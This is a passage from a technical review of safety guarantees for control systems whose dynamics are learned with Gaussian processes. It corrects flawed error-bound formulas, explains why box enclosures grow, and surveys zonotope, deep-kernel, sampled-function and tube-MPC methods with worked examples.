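Two formulas behind these results are wrong as printed, and both can make the error term too small. The paper sets

β = (R/σ_v) (B + R √(2 (Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))))

where R describes the noise, σ_v² is the noise variance used in the GP and Γ limits how much the data can reveal about f. Without noise, R is zero and so is β. The formula would then claim that the posterior mean equals the true function everywhere, however few the measurements. In the bound by Abbasi-Yadkori, the ratio R/σ_v multiplies only the noise term and leaves B alone. The experiments have R = 0.01 and σ_v close to 1, so if the software follows the printed formula, it shrinks the contribution of B about a hundredfold.

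The other formula is meant to supply B:

‖f‖ ≤ max |f| / √(min k)

with both extremes over the safe set. A small function can have a large norm if it wiggles enough, so no limit on size alone can work. Take the squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 on [0, 1] and the function k(x, 0) − k(x, 0.1). Its size never exceeds 0.0605, and the kernel is never below 0.6065, so the formula gives a limit of 0.078. The actual norm is 0.0999. The published proof compares two matrices entry by entry, which does not establish the positive semi-definiteness that it needs.

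According to the 2020 paper, the transition ranges work with any valid error bound. The published case studies show how the method behaves and how much computation it takes, but the probabilities they report need a corrected β and a justified B before anyone relies on them.

### Why chained boxes grow

A partition represents the set of possible states as many small boxes. A controller that plans ahead in real time usually does not have time to propagate them all, so it propagates a single box, enclosing the image of the box at each step in the box for the next. These boxes can grow very fast, even when every one-step bound is exact.

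Consider a system with two state variables and a GP with the linear kernel k(x, x′) = x · x′ for each. The training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the noise variance is 0.01, and the measurements are those of a rotation by 45 degrees. The posterior means are

m_1(x) = 0.7001 (x_1 − x_2)

m_2(x) = 0.7001 (x_1 + x_2)

Each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 1%, so every trajectory of the mean spirals into the origin. The initial set is the box where both coordinates lie within ±0.5.

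Both x_1 − x_2 and x_1 + x_2 lie in [−1, 1], so the tightest box after one step is ±0.7001. The states form a tilted square inside this box, leaving its corners empty. The second step starts from the whole box, including the corners, and gives ±0.9803. Two 45-degree turns make a quarter turn, so the true set after two steps is again an upright square, with half-width 0.4901, half that of the enclosure. After ten steps, the enclosure is ±14.5, while the true set is ±0.45.

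The learning error inflates the enclosure in another way when a method bounds each step separately. Suppose that a model predicts a next state of −x, and that the true next state is −x + e for a fixed unknown e between −0.1 and 0.1. After two steps the state is −(−x + e) + e = x, so the error cancels. Bounding each step separately allows e to be 0.1 in one step and −0.1 in the next, even though e is fixed, and gives x ± 0.2. This is the dependency problem again, now between time steps.

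### Finer partitions and more dimensions

Partitioning the set of possible states into boxes makes both kinds of growth shrink as the boxes get smaller. Each step can add an error proportional to the width of its starting boxes rather than the width of the whole set. The obstacle is the number of boxes. The nonlinear case study used 128 intervals per coordinate. At that resolution, a four-dimensional system would need 2.7 × 10⁸ boxes, which would take about 170 years to compute at 20 seconds per box.

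One way to reduce the data needed for a given accuracy is to change the model. In *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) pass inputs through a neural network before applying a squared exponential kernel. For each box of inputs, linear bounds on the network give a second box that contains all the network's outputs. The methods of Patanè and colleagues then bound the mean and variance over the second box, using one quadratic program and three linear programs. Finding the smallest and largest transition probabilities takes only a few evaluations of the Gaussian distribution function. The method also chooses the actions, so it designs a controller as well as checking one.

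Reed and colleagues report that this approach substantially outperformed earlier methods on systems with up to five dimensions and networks with up to three hidden layers of hundreds of neurons. They warn that a poorly trained network can make the kernel underestimate uncertainty. The guarantee assumes that the true dynamics are a random draw from the GP with the deep kernel, which is hard to check when the kernel was learned from data.

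Their transition probability also averages over the posterior at every step, as though the true function were drawn afresh each time. This can overstate safety. Suppose a machine starts at 0 and must stay within ±1 for ten steps. It drifts by the same unknown amount g at every step, where g is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. It stays in range only if g is within ±0.1, which has a probability of 68%. If g were drawn afresh at each step, the drifts would largely cancel and the probability would be above 99%. The overstatement matters most where the learned function is likely to be wrong in the same direction over a long stretch of the path.

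Other recent work does not use a GP. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) builds the interval model from noisy transitions and an upper limit on how fast the dynamics can change. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) estimates the probabilities for each coordinate of the next state separately. With two coordinates and 128 intervals per coordinate, this takes 256 probability ranges per box and action instead of 16,384. The method assumes that the coordinates of the next state are independent given the current state and action, and that the user knows a slope limit for each coordinate. On systems of up to four dimensions, it raised the certified probabilities by up to 25 percentage points over a state-of-the-art method without the factoring, and used up to 23 times less memory.

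### Zonotopes

Another remedy keeps a single set but represents it as a zonotope, which is the set of points c + ξ_1 g_1 + … + ξ_n g_n, where c is the centre, the vectors g_i are the generators and each ξ_i lies between −1 and 1. A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis. A linear map takes a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, whose centre and generators are the original ones multiplied by the map. In the rotation example, the two generators turn by 45 degrees at each step, and after ten steps the zonotope still equals the true set.

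A GP mean is not usually linear, so a method has to bound the rest. Li, Stouraitis and colleagues (2022), in *Set-based State Estimation with Probabilistic Consistency Guarantee under Epistemic Uncertainty*, replace the mean by its tangent at the centre, carry the zonotope through, and add a box for everything the tangent leaves out. In each coordinate, the half-width of that box for the learned part is

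½ L_m e² + β s(c) + β L_s √e

where e is the radius of the zonotope, L_m limits how fast the slope of the mean changes, and L_s limits how fast the standard deviation s changes. The box also has to cover the noise. The square root makes the last term large for small sets. For the squared exponential kernel, the kernel distance from the section on rates of change gives a limit proportional to e, which would be tighter there.

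The method adds a new box at every step, so it keeps the correlations that the mean creates while letting the learning error vary from step to step. Li and colleagues use it to track a state with the help of measurements. Their sets can grow rapidly during prediction, and informative measurements shrink them again, but a proof made in advance has no measurements to shrink the sets.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum over 15 time steps, with four starting points and ten runs from each. The share of steps at which the set contained the true state ranged from 83%, when both learned models came from a different region of angles, to 92%, when both also had data from the test region. Three standard filters with 95% confidence regions reached at most 38%. But the method's sets, which are zonotopes, were large, with an average radius of about 47 degrees in the angle. The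 filter that did best on this measure when both models were used outside their training region had a radius of 10 degrees and a more accurate point estimate. Each step of the method took 4 milliseconds. The researchers chose the factors β directly instead of computing them from the theory, so the 83% does not contradict their theorem, under which the sets contain the state at all steps with high probability.

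### Sampled functions

Both kinds of growth come from bounding one step at a time. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this growth by drawing whole functions from the posterior and simulating each over all the steps. In the example with next state −x + e, each sampled function has its own fixed e, so its errors cancel as they do in the real system.

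Simulating some samples does not normally prove anything, because the true function may differ from all of them. The key result is a number of samples N that makes it very likely that at least one is within ε of the true function at every input:

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − exp(−(C + φ(ε))))

The argument has three parts.

1. A function drawn from the GP stays within ε of zero everywhere with some small probability, written exp(−φ(ε)). Conditioning on data makes the draws cluster more tightly around the posterior mean, so the chance of staying within ε of the mean is at least as high.
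2. The true function is not the mean. If it lies in the RKHS, moving the target from the mean to the true function lowers this probability by at most a factor exp(−C), where C depends on the data and on the norm limit B.
3. Each sample therefore succeeds with probability at least exp(−(C + φ(ε))), independently of the others. N samples are enough to make the chance that they all fail at most δ/2. The other δ/2 covers the error bound used to compute C.

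This requires the norm limit, as the earlier error bounds do, but it does not require the true function to be a random draw from the GP.

The good sample may be wrong by up to ε at every step, and noise adds at most w. If the dynamics stretch distances by at most a factor L per step, the true state after k steps is within (ε + w)(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)) of the good sample's state, times a constant that depends on how the unknown part enters the dynamics. Nobody knows which sample is good, so the certified set is the union of balls of this radius around all N simulated states. The radius still grows exponentially when L is above 1, but the growth multiplies a small ε instead of the full learning error.

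A computer cannot store an entire random function, but the simulation needs its values only at the states it visits. The software draws the value at the current state, adds it to the data as a noise-free measurement, and draws the next value given the enlarged data set. All the values along a simulated path then come from the same function.

The first test was a car model in an evasive manoeuvre, with 45 training points and a horizon of 51 steps, or about three seconds. The certified set became tighter as the number of samples rose from 200 to 20,000 to 20 million, and with enough samples it stayed within the track limits. The factor L was 1.0016 in a suitably weighted distance, so the remaining error grew about 53-fold over the 51 steps. An earlier method by Koller and colleagues, which encloses the state in a sequence of ellipsoids, produced extremely large sets within 14 steps, and over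 longer horizons they became too large for the computer to handle.

The second test used the samples in a controller. Model predictive control plans a sequence of actions over a short horizon, applies the first one and plans again from the new state. Prajapat and colleagues choose actions that keep every sampled function within the limits. After each step they discard samples whose predictions have shifted too far for the sample to be within ε of the true function, which ensures that a valid plan still exists at the next step. The controller stabilised a simulated pendulum upright with 36 training points and 70 samples, for an ε of 0.002 and a confidence of 99.9%. With 70 samples, this confidence requires about one sample in ten to land within ε of the true function.

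The guarantee's weak point is φ(ε), which has no simple formula. Prajapat and colleagues estimate it by counting how many samples fall close to the mean, so the computed N is also an estimate. The number of samples rises steeply as ε shrinks, especially for Matérn kernels, where it can grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε. One solver iteration took about 105 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, seven times the pendulum's 15-millisecond time step.

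### Predictive control without boxes

A method that never bounds the posterior over a region appears in Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*. The controller plans a path z and surrounds it with a tube that contains the actual state x. Let g be the unknown part of the dynamics and m its posterior mean. The error that matters is the distance between the true value at x and the prediction at z:

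|g(x) − m(z)| ≤ |g(x) − g(z)| + |g(z) − m(z)| ≤ G |x − z| + β s(z)

The first term uses a bound G on the slope of the true function. Only the second term uses the GP, through its standard deviation at one point of the planned path.

To stop the tube from growing, the method adds feedback and measures distance with a contraction metric. This is a way of measuring distance, possibly different at each state, under which feedback pulls any two nearby trajectories together at a rate ρ. The size r of the tube then follows one equation:

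dr/dt = −(ρ − L) r + c β s(z) + w

Here L is the effect of the slope limit in this metric, c is a constant and w is the effect of outside disturbances. If ρ exceeds L, the tube shrinks wherever the other terms are small. With ρ − L = 0.6 and c β s(z) + w constant at 0.03, r settles at 0.05. Dubied and colleagues point out that sets carried forward as boxes or balls often grow exponentially, even for stable linear systems, as in the rotation example.

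The controller was tested on a simulated drone with six state variables and an unknown vertical force near the ground, using 52 training points and a horizon of 7.5 seconds. Its tube stayed bounded, while the ellipsoid method of Koller and colleagues diverged after about one second.

When the model keeps learning in flight, new data narrow the error band but also move the mean, so the new band may extend outside the old one and invalidate the current plan. Dubied and colleagues keep several successive models and use the intersection of their bands, which can only shrink. The planner may also combine the old and new means, so the previous prediction always remains available. The version that learned in flight reached its target region 6% faster and had 9% lower cost.

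The method requires more in advance than a certificate over boxes. Before operation, the user must find a contraction metric, which took 5.5 minutes for the drone, and for some systems the search finds none. The user must also know bounds on the derivative of the unknown function. In the simulation, Dubied and colleagues computed these from the true function, which a real user does not have. They also set β to 3.0 instead of deriving it from a norm bound, so the simulation does not test the stated probability. Each solver iteration took 51 milliseconds, or 89 with learning, so fewer than three fit into the 150 milliseconds between control updates, although the solver may use up to 50 iterations.
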